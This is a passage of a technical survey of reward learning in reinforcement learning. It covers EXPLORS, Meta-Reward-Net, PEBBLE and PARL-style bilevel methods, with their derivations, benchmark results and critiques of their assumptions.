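The last term is a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. It equals λ/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state plus a constant that limits the size of the first bonus. If λ and the constant are both 1, the bonus is 1 for a new state, 0.5 after 3 visits and 0.1 after 99. The agent can receive this bonus from the first step, even if it hasn't received any other reward.

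The learned term R_φ takes over once true rewards arrive. For each step of a recent episode, EXPLORS compares the true return that followed with its estimate of the return from that state. If the true return is higher, EXPLORS raises the learned reward of the chosen action relative to the other actions in that state. Its derivation uses a simplified learner that optimizes only very near-term reward, so the learned reward has to favor good actions immediately, much as it must with BARFI's low discount factor.

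Devidze and colleagues derived a theorem that illustrates what each term contributes. It gives the number of steps a simplified learner needs to find the best policy in a line of states. The only reward is at the right end, n₁ steps from where the agent starts, and there are n₂ useless states to the agent's left. The last column applies their formulas to n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

| Added to the true reward | Steps needed | With 20 and 40 states |
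|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

The learned reward alone doesn't improve the lower bound, because the agent first has to find the goal by luck. The bonus takes the agent there quickly, but the factor n₁ suggests that the learner still needs about one trip for each state on the way. With both terms, the learner needs only the first success. These figures depend on simplified versions of the learner and of both reward terms, so they are more useful for explaining what each term contributes than for predicting training times.

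Devidze and colleagues then ran the full method, EXPLORS, on a line of the same size, a grid with four rooms, and a corridor where the agent has to pick the one correct key out of ten before going to the goal. In all three, EXPLORS beat the true reward, the bonus and the learned reward, each used alone. It also beat versions of LIRPG and of SORS, a method that ranks the agent's own episodes by true return and fits a reward to the ranking. The LIRPG comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers used their own variant, which does not compute meta-gradients as the original does.

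All three worlds are small, and *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the thesis that restates this work, leaves continuous states and actions to later research. An agent in a continuous space rarely returns to exactly the same state, so visit counts need some way of grouping states. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses density estimates for continuous and high-dimensional states. Its method improved learning speed and stability on tasks with extremely rare rewards.

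Devidze and colleagues also tested what happens when a small reward is easier to find than the large one. In the line and the grid, they placed a reward of 0.01 away from the goal, which was worth 1. In the corridor, they gave 0.01 for arriving with a wrong key. There, the LIRPG variant, the SORS variant and the learned reward without a bonus all did worse than the true reward alone. They received an outer signal from the small reward, and the learned reward could then strengthen the agent's preference for that reward. The exploration bonus helped EXPLORS keep searching until it found the larger reward.

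## Meta-Reward-Net and learning from few preference labels

EXPLORS keeps exploring until it finds a true reward for its outer loop to learn from. If people's preferences are the only information about the goal, the agent never receives a true reward, and the outer loop needs a different signal. *Meta-Reward-Net* (MRN; Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses the preference labels as that signal. MRN trains part of the agent on the learned reward, tests how well that part predicts the labels, and changes the reward to improve the predictions. It was designed to need fewer labels, since each one takes a person's time.

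The Q-function estimates the discounted future reward for each action in each state. The Q-learning agents of 2010 stored these estimates in a table. MRN computes them with a neural network Q_ω(s, a), with weights ω, so it can also produce an estimate for a state the agent has never visited.

### PEBBLE and the scripted teacher

MRN is an extension of PEBBLE, a method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021. A PEBBLE agent learns by SAC (soft actor-critic), which stores every step the agent takes in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. For each stored step from s to s′, the Q-function moves toward the learned reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It does so by minimizing

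J(ω, φ) = the average of [Q_ω(s, a) − r_φ(s, a) − γV(s′)]².

The value V(s′) comes from a second, slower-changing copy of the Q-function and includes an entropy bonus. The policy then shifts toward actions with high Q-values, also with an entropy bonus.

PEBBLE adds two techniques to reduce the number of labels needed. For about the first 9,000 steps, the agent's only reward is a bonus for reaching a wide variety of states, so that even the earliest clips show varied behavior. Whenever the learned reward changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all the steps in the replay buffer, so the agent can keep learning from old experience.

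Every few thousand steps, the algorithm selects pairs of clips, usually 50 steps long, and a teacher labels which clip in each pair is better. The algorithm then fits the reward to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, as in ordinary preference learning. Liu and colleagues call this fitting criterion the supervised loss. In their experiments, the reward is the average output of three networks, and the algorithm selects pairs on which the three disagree.

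SURF, a 2022 extension of PEBBLE, gets more training data out of the same labels. It trains on different parts of the labeled clips, and it uses the reward model's predictions as labels for unlabeled pairs when the model is confident about them.

The teacher in these experiments is a short program that adds up the true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. The agent receives only the choice. With a scripted teacher, researchers can repeat an experiment many times without paying anyone to watch clips, and they can measure the agent's true return at the end. But people sometimes make mistakes or find two clips hard to compare, and the basic version of the program doesn't reproduce this.

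How much labeling mistakes matter depends on the task. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) compared six kinds of scripted teacher. With 1,000 labels on a running robot called Cheetah, PEBBLE scored 0.87 with the perfect teacher and 0.82 with one that sometimes made mistakes, a difference well within the spread between runs. Robot-arm tasks can be much more sensitive. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PEBBLE's average return on a hammering task was 2,478 when 10% of the labels were wrong at random and 468 when 40% were. On the Sweep Into task, it fell from 850 to 37. Liu and colleagues list MRN's reliance on feedback quality as one of its limitations.

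### One cycle of Meta-Reward-Net

At regular intervals, MRN interrupts the ordinary training for an outer step. It first makes a copy of the Q-function and gives the copy one trial update on the current learned reward:

ω̂ = ω − α ∇ω J(ω, φ)

The real Q-function does not change yet. MRN then tests how well the copy predicts the teacher's choices. It scores each clip by the copy's Q-value for the clip's first state and action, and puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed rewards.

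The outer loss L(ω̂) is the average of −log P(the teacher's choice). If the preferred clip starts with a Q-value of 3 and the other with 2, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If the values are swapped, it is 1.31.

The next step is to change the reward so that the copy would have predicted better. The reward parameters φ affect the outer loss only through the trial update, and within that update only r_φ contains them. For one stored step (s, a) from the batch, the chain rule gives

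∇φ L = h · ∇φ r_φ(s, a), with h = 2α · ∇ω̂ L(ω̂) · ∇ω Q_ω(s, a).

The number h measures how the outer loss would respond if the trial update had pushed the Q-value of that step higher. If h is negative, a higher Q-value would have improved the predictions, so MRN raises the reward for the step. If h is positive, it lowers the reward. Averaged over the batch, the update is

φ ← φ − β · (the average of h · ∇φ r_φ(s, a)).

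MRN then discards the copy, recalculates the rewards of the same batch with the new φ, and makes the real updates to the Q-function and the policy.

Like LIRPG, MRN computes a one-step meta-gradient, but it differentiates through an update of the Q-function instead of the policy. Unlike BARFI, it doesn't use the conditions that hold at convergence, even though the paper's full title calls the reward "implicitly differentiable".

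MRN also keeps PEBBLE's supervised loss. Liu and colleagues argue that the reward needs both losses, because the supervised loss keeps it consistent with the labels and the outer loss makes the Q-function more accurate, which improves the policy.

The Meta-Reward-Net paper also proves that the gradient of the outer loss approaches zero as training gets longer, if the functions are smooth, their derivatives stay bounded and the step sizes are small enough. The reward therefore settles down, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the Q-function will predict the labels well or that the policy will be good.

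### Results with 100 to 10,000 labels

Liu and colleagues tested MRN on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-world and on three walking or running robots from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), using more preference labels for harder tasks.

| Task | Benchmark | Labels | Steps between outer updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | DMControl | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah | DMControl | 100 | 5,000 |
| Quadruped | DMControl | 700 | 3,000 |
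| Button Press | Meta-world | 100 | 5,000 |
| Window Open | Meta-world | 100 | 5,000 |
| Door Open | Meta-world | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | Meta-world | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sweep Into | Meta-world | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Hammer | Meta-world | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Liu and colleagues compared MRN with PEBBLE, SURF and Preference PPO, which is a version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Each method had ten runs per task and the same number of labels. MRN did better than all three on both benchmarks, and they describe its lead on Meta-world as large. Preference PPO failed on most of the Meta-world tasks, and SURF did about as well as PEBBLE on DMControl. On Meta-world, every method that learned from preferences did worse than SAC trained on the true reward.

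The comparison slightly favors MRN. PEBBLE and SURF ran with their published settings, while MRN used four different values across the nine tasks for the interval between outer updates, a setting only MRN has.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of labels on Walker and Door Open, using 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 labels with five runs each. MRN's advantage was clearest with few labels, and the results of the three methods they compared converged as the number grew. They concluded that the extra labels had removed the shortage that MRN compensates for.

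They also checked whether MRN learns a more accurate Q-function by comparing each method's Q-values with the true ones for ten recorded episodes. The figures are mean squared errors over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Walker | Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| SURF | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.32 |
| MRN | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| SAC with the true reward | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |

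MRN has the lowest error of the three preference methods on both tasks, but the evidence is weak. With ten runs each, the gap between PEBBLE and MRN is about 1.4 standard errors on Walker and 1.6 on Door Open, and differences of that size often arise by chance.

### Why predicting labels is not the same as performing well

The outer losses of LIRPG, BiPaRS and BARFI all contain the agent's true return. MRN's outer loss instead uses the same labels as its supervised loss, so it can't add any information about what the teacher wants. Hyperparameter tuning uses validation data to detect settings that only fit the training data, but MRN has no separate data for this check.

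A Q-function can also predict a label wrongly even when it estimates future rewards accurately. Liu and colleagues justify the test by treating the Q-value at the start of a clip as the clip's expected return, but that Q-value also includes the rewards expected after the clip. If the reward is the same at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the first 50 steps of a long episode contribute only about 40% of the Q-value. Even for those 50 steps, the Q-value is the return expected if the current policy chooses every action after the first, regardless of the actions in the clip.

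Suppose one clip shows a robot that starts out standing still and then begins to walk. In another, the robot is already running at the start, but it trips and spends the rest of the clip on the ground. The teacher prefers the first clip because its total reward is higher. If the current policy no longer trips, an accurate Q-function gives the start of the second clip a higher value. This ranking is an error under the outer loss, so training changes the reward to reverse it.

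Such cases are more likely when the clips show old behavior. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the clips PEBBLE selects for labeling are often ones its current policy would be unlikely to produce. PARL, a later bilevel method, instead uses labels on clips from the trained policy.

Writing out h for a single labeled pair shows how the outer loss changes the reward:

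h = −2α · (1 − P) · [K(preferred) − K(rejected)]

P is the probability the copy assigned to the teacher's choice. K(preferred) is the dot product of two gradients of the Q-function, one at the stored step and one at the first step of the preferred clip. K(rejected) is the same product for the rejected clip. K is large and positive when the network treats the two steps as similar, so raising the Q-value of one also raises the other's.

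So the outer loss raises the reward of stored steps that resemble the start of a preferred clip and lowers the reward of those that resemble the start of a rejected one. If the Q-function were a table, K would be zero except where a stored step exactly matched the first step of a labeled clip, and almost no stored steps would have any effect. With a neural network, MRN spreads the information in the labels to similar unlabeled experience. SURF's pseudo-labels have a related purpose.

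The factor 1 − P provides some feedback from the learner, because pairs that the Q-function ranks wrongly have much more influence than pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently. But this feedback measures only how well the Q-function agrees with the labels. The derivative treats the value of the next state as fixed and doesn't pass through the policy, so it leaves out how a change in the reward would change what the agent does.

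In the earlier two-action example, an episode lasts one step, so a fully trained Q-function equals the learned reward, and the outer loss equals the supervised loss. For a judge who picks A 73% of the time, both are lowest at a reward gap of 1. The two losses differ only while the Q-function is catching up with the reward. If both Q-values start at 0 and the trial update moves them a tenth of the way to the learned reward, the outer loss is lowest at a reward gap of 10, because that would bring the gap in the updated copy of the Q-function to 1 in a single step. The outer loss therefore pushes the reward gap above 1 to make the Q-function catch up faster, while the supervised loss pulls it back toward 1.

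In longer tasks the two losses can also differ at convergence, because of what happens after a clip ends. This difference does not obviously improve the reward. It could help if preferred clips tend to start in good states, which seems plausible when a clip is a short sample of a long, steady behavior such as walking.

### Feedback or regularization

MRN's gains might instead come from regularization, meaning any constraint that keeps a flexible model from fitting noise in a small data set. A hundred labels can't determine the many thousands of weights in a reward network. A second loss that constrains the reward on thousands of unlabeled steps narrows the range of possible weights, even if it measures nothing about performance.

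MRN's shrinking advantage fits this explanation, since regularization usually helps most when data are scarce. Correcting a reward for the behavior it produces should help even when labels are plentiful, since Tien and colleagues fitted their rewards to over 50,000 labels and the policies still failed. However, if PEBBLE is already close to the best possible result on Walker and Door Open with 2,000 labels, no method could do much better there.

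Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) obtained a similar pattern without an outer loop in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They also trained PEBBLE's reward network to predict an internal representation of the next state from the current state and action. This task needs no labels, so the network could learn from every step in the replay buffer. The scores below are shares of the performance the same learner reached with the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

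| Labels | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, with prediction task | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Cheetah, with prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 62% | 35% | 70% |
| 100 | 34% | 78% | 40% | 64% |
| 500 | 74% | 90% | 86% | 94% |

The prediction task contains no information about the goal or about how well the policy is doing. Yet it produced large gains with few labels and smaller ones with 500, although the gain on Quadruped was still large with 500. So a large advantage that shrinks as labels accumulate can't by itself show that a method benefits from feedback about performance.

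Limiting which weights can change is another way to regularize. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) started with a reward function that could already train a robot arm to close a drawer, and fine-tuned it on 200 labels that favored closing the drawer from the right. Fine-tuning the original weights produced a reward function that gave high values only to a narrow range of behavior, and the robot could end up pushing against the table without closing the drawer. Freezing those weights and training a small set of additional ones largely preserved the robot's ability to close the drawer.

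MRN also changes its reward more often than PEBBLE. On Walker, all 100 labels arrive within the first 200,000 of the million training steps. PEBBLE normally refits its reward when new labels arrive, so its reward would stop changing at that point. MRN's outer updates run every 1,000 steps on this task, whether or not new labels arrive, so about 800 of them come after the last label. Some of MRN's advantage might come from this additional training on the same labels. Giving PEBBLE as many extra supervised updates would test this, and using separate labels for MRN's outer loss would show whether its reward generalizes better.

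### How MRN has fared in later comparisons

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative later test in *SENIOR*. They added MRN's outer loop to PEBBLE, RUNE and their own method, SENIOR, and trained each on six Meta-world tasks, with 250 or 1,000 labels from a perfect scripted teacher. RUNE is PEBBLE with an exploration bonus for states about which the reward networks disagree. SENIOR has the teacher compare pairs of clips in which the arm moves noticeably and in different directions. It also gives a bonus for visiting places that are common in preferred clips but the agent has rarely reached. The success rates below are averages over the six tasks after a million steps, with five runs per task.

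| Method | Without MRN | With MRN | Tasks better / equal / worse with MRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% | 54% | 3 / 1 / 2 |
| RUNE | 60% | 70% | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| SENIOR | 86% | 97% | 6 / 0 / 0 |

The two methods in the first row chose their clips differently, so the almost negligible difference between their results does not isolate the effect of MRN. PEBBLE picked clips that covered a wide range of states, while MRN picked pairs on which the reward networks disagreed. In the other two rows, the methods being compared chose clips in the same way, and the outer loop added about ten percentage points. This is the best evidence that MRN's gains extend beyond the original experiments, but it does not show whether the gains come from feedback or from regularization.

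The results are less consistent on individual tasks. Liu and colleagues had reported that MRN was ahead on several tasks, including Door Open. Ni and colleagues also used 1,000 labels and the same interval between outer updates, but in their Door Open runs MRN succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 60% for PEBBLE. Adding MRN to RUNE also lowered the success rate on this task, from 60% to 42%, while adding it to SENIOR raised it from 80% to 100%. Each method had five runs, so some of this variation is probably chance.

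Ni and colleagues also retrained the methods on four tasks modeled on a real setup and transferred the policies to a physical robot arm. They tried each method's best policy from all its runs 20 times. MRN closed a real door in 80% of attempts and PEBBLE in 45%, although both had succeeded 95% of the time in simulation. MRN succeeded only one more time than PEBBLE at opening a door and at opening a box, and four more times at closing a box.

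The choice of clips had a larger effect than the outer loop. SENIOR's way of choosing clips, together with its exploration bonus, raised PEBBLE's average success rate by 33 points. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* had earlier proposed a simpler method, QPA, which selects clips of recent behavior for labeling so that the labels concern what the current policy does. QPA did better than MRN, run with the settings from the original MRN paper, on most of the walking and running tasks. On the six robot-arm tasks of Ni and colleagues, however, their averages were nearly the same, at 53% for QPA and 54% for MRN.

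Other additions also work with MRN. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 50,000 steps of random behavior, gave every step the lowest possible reward, and trained the reward network on them before collecting any labels. They tested this with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN on nine tasks. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and significantly harmed none. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, started from a reward written by an engineer or a language model and used labels to learn a correction to it. They report that this reduced the experience needed by PEBBLE, SURF and MRN.

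Muslimani and Taylor argue that methods of this kind need tests with people, because algorithms can rank differently under human and simulated feedback. They tested their own pre-training method with 16 participants. Liu and colleagues tested MRN only with a scripted teacher that never made mistakes, and Ni and colleagues used the same kind of teacher for the MRN success rates they report in simulation. MRN uses each label in two losses, so a wrong label affects both.

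Recent studies have often left MRN out of their comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used PEBBLE, SURF and QPA as its preference-learning baselines. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a newer bilevel method on Walker with 100 labels and on Door Open with 1,000, the same tasks and numbers of labels Liu and colleagues used, but compared it with PEBBLE instead of MRN.

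## PARL and the mathematics of learning from preferences at two levels

Meta-Reward-Net treats its preference labels as fixed data, but changing the reward changes the policy, and with it the behavior that people will judge next. Chakraborty and colleagues built this dependence into the outer problem of their framework, PARL, whose algorithm is called A-PARL. Later papers reduced the computation needed for the hypergradient and worked out how much data such methods need.

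### Labels that change with the reward

The method of Christiano and colleagues already collected fresh labels as the policy changed, but the step that refits the reward ignores the next policy. It picks the reward that best fits the labels on hand, although training on that reward will lead to different behavior, which the reward may fit less well. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this is the wrong objective. PARL instead scores a reward on the behavior it will produce:

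upper level: choose φ to maximize F(φ) = the average of log P_φ(the teacher's choice) over pairs of clips that π(φ) produces

lower level: π(φ) = the policy with the highest expected return under r_φ

P_φ is the Bradley-Terry probability, and the teacher is whoever labels the clips. The reward parameters φ affect the upper level through both the predictions and the clips. In hyperparameter tuning, by contrast, the validation data don't depend on the settings being tested. Most bilevel algorithms assume fixed data like this, so they don't apply directly.

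Preference learning is a special case of PARL, which allows any score for the policy's behavior at the upper level. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer positions a workbench so that a robot arm uses as little energy as possible. In another, a government sets tax rates to raise social welfare, while each household decides how much to work and consume.

### Deriving the hypergradient

Let ℓ be the log probability that the reward gives to the teacher's choice for one pair of clips, and let ρ be the probability that the policy produces this pair. F is the average of ℓ, weighted by ρ. Both depend on φ, so the product rule gives two terms:

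∇φ F = the average of ∇φ ℓ + the average of ℓ · ∇φ log ρ

The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This identity turns the second term into an average that one can estimate from sampled clips.

The first term is ordinary preference fitting. The second changes the reward so that the policy produces more of the pairs for which ℓ is high. To compute it, we need to know how the probability of a clip depends on φ. That probability is a product of the chance of the starting state, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on φ, so

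∇φ log ρ = Σ ∇φ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the sum runs over all steps of both clips. The policy depends on φ only through its trained parameters θ, so the remaining unknown is dθ/dφ.

Chakraborty and colleagues find it by implicit differentiation, as BARFI does. Let J(θ, φ) be the expected return under r_φ of the policy with parameters θ. When φ changes, ∇θ J has to stay zero at the optimum. The new reward changes this gradient by A, its derivative with respect to φ, and the shift of the optimum changes it by H · dθ/dφ, where H is the policy Hessian. The two effects have to cancel, which gives the same formula as for BARFI:

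A + H · dθ/dφ = 0, and therefore dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A

A is the mixed derivative of J, taken once with respect to θ and once with respect to φ. It measures how much a change in the reward changes the gradient of the return with respect to the policy parameters. H measures how sharply the return curves around the optimum. The same change in the gradient moves the optimal policy less when the peak is sharp than when it is nearly flat, which is why the formula contains the inverse of H.

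Both matrices follow from the policy gradient. Write Sₜ for the sum of ∇θ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ) over all steps j up to t. Then

∇θ J = the average of Σₜ γᵗ r_φ(sₜ, aₜ) Sₜ.

With θ fixed, φ appears only in the reward, so we get A by replacing the reward with its gradient:

A = the average of Σₜ γᵗ Sₜ ∇φ r_φ(sₜ, aₜ)ᵀ

The Hessian takes more care, because θ affects both Sₜ and the probability of each trajectory. The product rule gives

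H = the average of Σₜ γᵗ r_φ(sₜ, aₜ) · (∇θ Sₜ + Sₜ Sₜᵀ).

The formula in the PARL paper leaves out the second part, Sₜ Sₜᵀ. The appendix uses the same short formula in its proofs, so this is not a misprint in a single line. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, no entropy bonus, and an even chance of each action, the second derivative of the return with respect to the logit gap is 0, but the short formula gives −0.125. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the task, but the short formula then gives −2.625.

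A-PARL updates the reward without waiting for the policy to converge. In each round, it takes K policy gradient steps on the current reward, evaluates the formulas above as if the resulting policy were optimal, and takes one step to update the reward.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the hypergradient's squared length, averaged over T rounds, is at most a constant divided by T. A hypergradient of zero marks a stationary point of F, such as a local optimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible reward.

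In the 1/T rate, T is the number of reward updates only. In the proof, the number of policy updates per round grows by one each time, so 1,000 rounds require about 500,000 policy updates. The proof also assumes exact gradient oracles, meaning that the algorithm uses the true average in each formula instead of an estimate from samples. An experimenter therefore can't use the theorem to work out how many episodes or labels to collect.

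The rewards and policies have to be bounded and smooth, and the inner problem has to meet three stronger conditions:

- It has a unique optimum, so that each reward leads to one policy.
- It satisfies a Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. The squared length of the policy gradient is always at least some fixed multiple of the gap between the current return and the best one. This rules out plateaus far from the optimum and guarantees steady progress.
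- The return curves in every direction, so that H has an inverse and the inverse stays bounded.

Even the two-action example violates the PL condition without an entropy bonus. With a reward gap of 1, the return is 1 − p below the best possible, and the squared gradient is p²(1 − p)². The squared gradient divided by the shortfall is p²(1 − p), which is 0.125 when p = 0.5 and 0.0098 when p = 0.99. This ratio approaches zero as p approaches 1, so the squared gradient can't stay above any fixed positive multiple of the shortfall. There is also no optimal θ, because p reaches 1 only at an infinite logit gap.

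Chakraborty and colleagues state that softmax policies satisfy the PL condition. But Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024) point out in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* that researchers have established only a weaker version, in which the multiple can vary from policy to policy. The PARL appendix also argues that H has an inverse for softmax policies, but it starts from the short formula, so the argument doesn't work. The 1/T rate probably still holds after the correction. Under the paper's other assumptions, the missing part is bounded and smooth, so including it should change only the constants.

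### Tests on three robot tasks

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL with five seeds per task on Walker, Door Open and Button Press, three of the tasks on which Liu and colleagues had tested MRN. The labels came from simulated teachers. To make the teachers more like people, the researchers had them choose with some randomness, make mistakes, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE or SURF to come close to the return of an agent trained on the true reward. In recordings from Door Open after 500,000 steps, A-PARL's robot opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

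PEBBLE is a rough control because it ran with the same learning settings but fits its reward without the second term of the hypergradient. It is less clear what A-PARL added to PEBBLE in practice. The researchers computed meta-gradients with standard software and also used first-order approximations, which leave out second derivatives, so the tested algorithm may differ a good deal from the one in the theorem. As with MRN, additional training on the same labels could also explain part of the gain.

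The comparison with SURF is weaker because Chakraborty and colleagues limited SURF's data augmentation and pseudo-labels, and they acknowledge that more of both could have improved it significantly. They did not compare A-PARL with MRN.

### Behavior that is easy to tell apart

PARL's outer signal for preferences is a likelihood under the learned reward. It measures how well that reward predicts the teacher's choices, not how much the teacher likes the policy's behavior. The log-likelihood ℓ of a choice is close to 0 when the reward predicts it confidently and correctly, −0.69 when the prediction is an even chance, and −4.6 when the reward assigns the teacher's choice a probability of only 1%.

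The second term of the hypergradient moves the policy toward pairs with high ℓ. This can be useful because the learned reward's confident mistakes lower ℓ so much. In the feeding task of Tien and colleagues, a teacher who saw the spoon behind the patient's head would contradict the learned reward, and the second term would steer the policy away from that behavior. Ordinary fitting on fresh labels would also correct this mistake, by changing the reward's predictions.

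But ℓ is also low when two clips are equally good, because no reward function can then predict which one will be preferred. A policy that always behaves correctly produces only such pairs.

In the two-action example, the judge again picks A over B 73% of the time, and the policy trains with an entropy bonus at temperature 1. Each label now compares two actions drawn independently from the policy. If the actions are the same, the choice is a coin flip and ℓ is −0.693 whatever the reward. If they differ, ℓ averages −0.582 at the true reward gap of 1. F can therefore rise if the two actions differ more often, which happens most when the policy picks A half the time.

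| Reward gap | Policy picks A | F | Where this gap comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.693 | Starting point |
| 0.8 | 69% | −0.647 | Maximum of F |
| 1 | 73% | −0.650 | Ordinary fitting on fresh labels |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.702 | On the way up, if the outer signal is the true return |

Ordinary fitting finds the true gap of 1. PARL's objective peaks at 0.8, which makes both the reward and the policy slightly worse. As the gap grows without limit, F returns to −0.693, so a perfect policy scores no better than a random one.

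The contrast is larger when the teacher always prefers A to B. Ordinary fitting then keeps raising the gap, and the policy's probability of picking A approaches 100%. But F is highest at a gap of about 1.2, where the policy picks A only 77% of the time.

The example exaggerates the effect, because two real clips are rarely identical. If the teacher skipped identical pairs, F would peak at the true gap. But clips that differ can also be hard to rank. Suppose one robot always walks equally well, so its labels are coin flips and F is −0.69. Another robot falls in half its clips, so half of its pairs contain exactly one fall. If the reward predicts those choices with 99% confidence, F is about −0.35, so the worse robot gets the higher score.

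This weakness comes from the choice of outer signal, not from bilevel optimization in general. In PARL's workbench example, the outer signal is the arm's energy use, which doesn't improve just because behavior becomes more predictable. The robot experiments also show no sign of the problem, since A-PARL's true returns were high. However, the approximations make it uncertain how strongly the second term influenced those policies.

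### Replacing the Hessian with ordinary value estimates

Yang and colleagues avoided the Hessian altogether. Their algorithm, SoBiRL, relies on an entropy bonus, which gives the optimal policy a simple form. Let Q*(s, a) and V*(s) be the highest achievable values of an action and a state, with the bonus included. At temperature 1, the optimal policy satisfies

log π(a | s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

so the derivative of the policy with respect to φ follows from the derivatives of these two values. Differentiating the equations that define them gives

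∇φ Q*(s, a) = ∇φ r_φ(s, a) + γ · the average of ∇φ V*(s′)

∇φ V*(s) = the average of ∇φ Q*(s, a) over the policy's actions.

These are the usual equations for expected discounted rewards, with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward. One can therefore estimate ∇φ Q*(s, a) by taking action a in state s, then following the policy and adding up the discounted reward gradients. PGRD used nearly the same recursion to differentiate through a planner. In the two-action example, the formula gives 1 − p as the derivative of log p with respect to the reward gap, which matches the earlier result from implicit differentiation.

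The method still needs a nearly optimal policy, since the formula holds only at the inner optimum. It also needs many estimates that start from particular states and actions, each a vector with one entry per reward parameter.

In return, the theory no longer needs a PL condition or an invertible Hessian. For finite sets of states and actions, Yang and colleagues proved that the number of reward updates needed to bring the squared length of the hypergradient down to a target ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, the same order as PARL's rate. A second version, for environments with known transition probabilities, needs only a constant number of inner steps per reward update.

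In tests on the Atari game BeamRider with five seeds, SoBiRL learned from 3,000 pairs of trajectories. It scored higher than the method of Christiano and colleagues, and about the same as SAC trained on the true reward.

SoBiRL's learned reward predicted only about 54% of the preferences correctly, compared with about 85% for the reward from Christiano and colleagues' method. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the second term of the hypergradient, which in their view moves the reward toward one that trains better policies but is somewhat less accurate. But both terms belong to the gradient of the same likelihood. If the outer loop had made the clips easy to tell apart, the accuracy should have been high.

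The result is therefore evidence against that worry in this one game, but it does not explain the better score. Perhaps SoBiRL's policy played so consistently that its games were hard to rank. The outer loop may also have failed to maximize its objective, in which case the gain came from something else in the training.

In 2024, Thoma and colleagues published HPGD, a related method for contextual bilevel reinforcement learning, in which the policy's task also depends on random circumstances outside the designer's control. HPGD likewise needs no Hessian, and it works with sampled estimates of the hypergradient instead of exact values.

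### Comparing two policies instead

The penalty method of Zeng and colleagues amounts to comparing two policies. One trains on the learned reward. The other trains on the learned reward plus the outer signal, multiplied by a small weight w. The second policy shows how the outer signal would like the behavior to change, and the algorithm adjusts the reward to favor whatever that policy does more often. If the outer signal doesn't depend on φ directly, the hypergradient is approximately

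(1/w) · (∇φ J for the second policy − ∇φ J for the first policy).

In the two-action example with a reward gap of 0, w = 0.1 and the true value as the outer signal, the first policy picks A 50% of the time and the second picks it 52.498% of the time. Dividing the difference, 0.02498, by w gives 0.2498, close to the exact hypergradient of 0.25.

A smaller w makes this approximation more accurate but also amplifies noise. As with the black-box search, 100 trials per policy are too few, because the standard error after division by w is about 0.7, almost three times the hypergradient.

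Earlier penalty methods for reinforcement learning trained both policies nearly to convergence before every change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues update the reward, the policies and the value estimates together, with smaller steps for the reward than for the policies. They also lower the temperature of the entropy bonus over time, so that the algorithm approaches a solution to the original problem, which has no such bonus. They describe their method as the first with a proof for that problem.

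The proof still assumes that the Hessian is invertible for every policy, although the algorithm never computes it. Taken literally, this assumption can't hold for the policies in the proof, which have a separate logit for each action. Adding the same number to all the logits in a state doesn't change the policy, so the return is flat in that direction. One could exclude such directions, but the curvature also vanishes as a policy becomes nearly deterministic. A weaker condition might be enough for the result.

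### How many samples the methods need

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) extends SoBiRL's formula to continuous states and actions. A neural network usually can't represent the exact softmax policy there, so the equations for ∇φ Q* and ∇φ V* no longer hold exactly. The paper's algorithm, AHO, learns substitutes for these gradients that satisfy the same kind of recursion, much as Q-learning learns ordinary values.

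AHO needs about 1/ε reward updates, each with a batch of about 1/ε samples, or about 1/ε² samples in total. Inner training length and episode length add only logarithmic factors. The best earlier penalty method needed about 1/ε³, because a smaller w requires larger batches to average out the amplified noise. AHO's error levels off at a floor that depends on how well the networks can represent the softmax policy and the Q-function.

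The table compares these results, leaving out logarithmic factors. The figure for HPGD is the one that Zeng and colleagues list.

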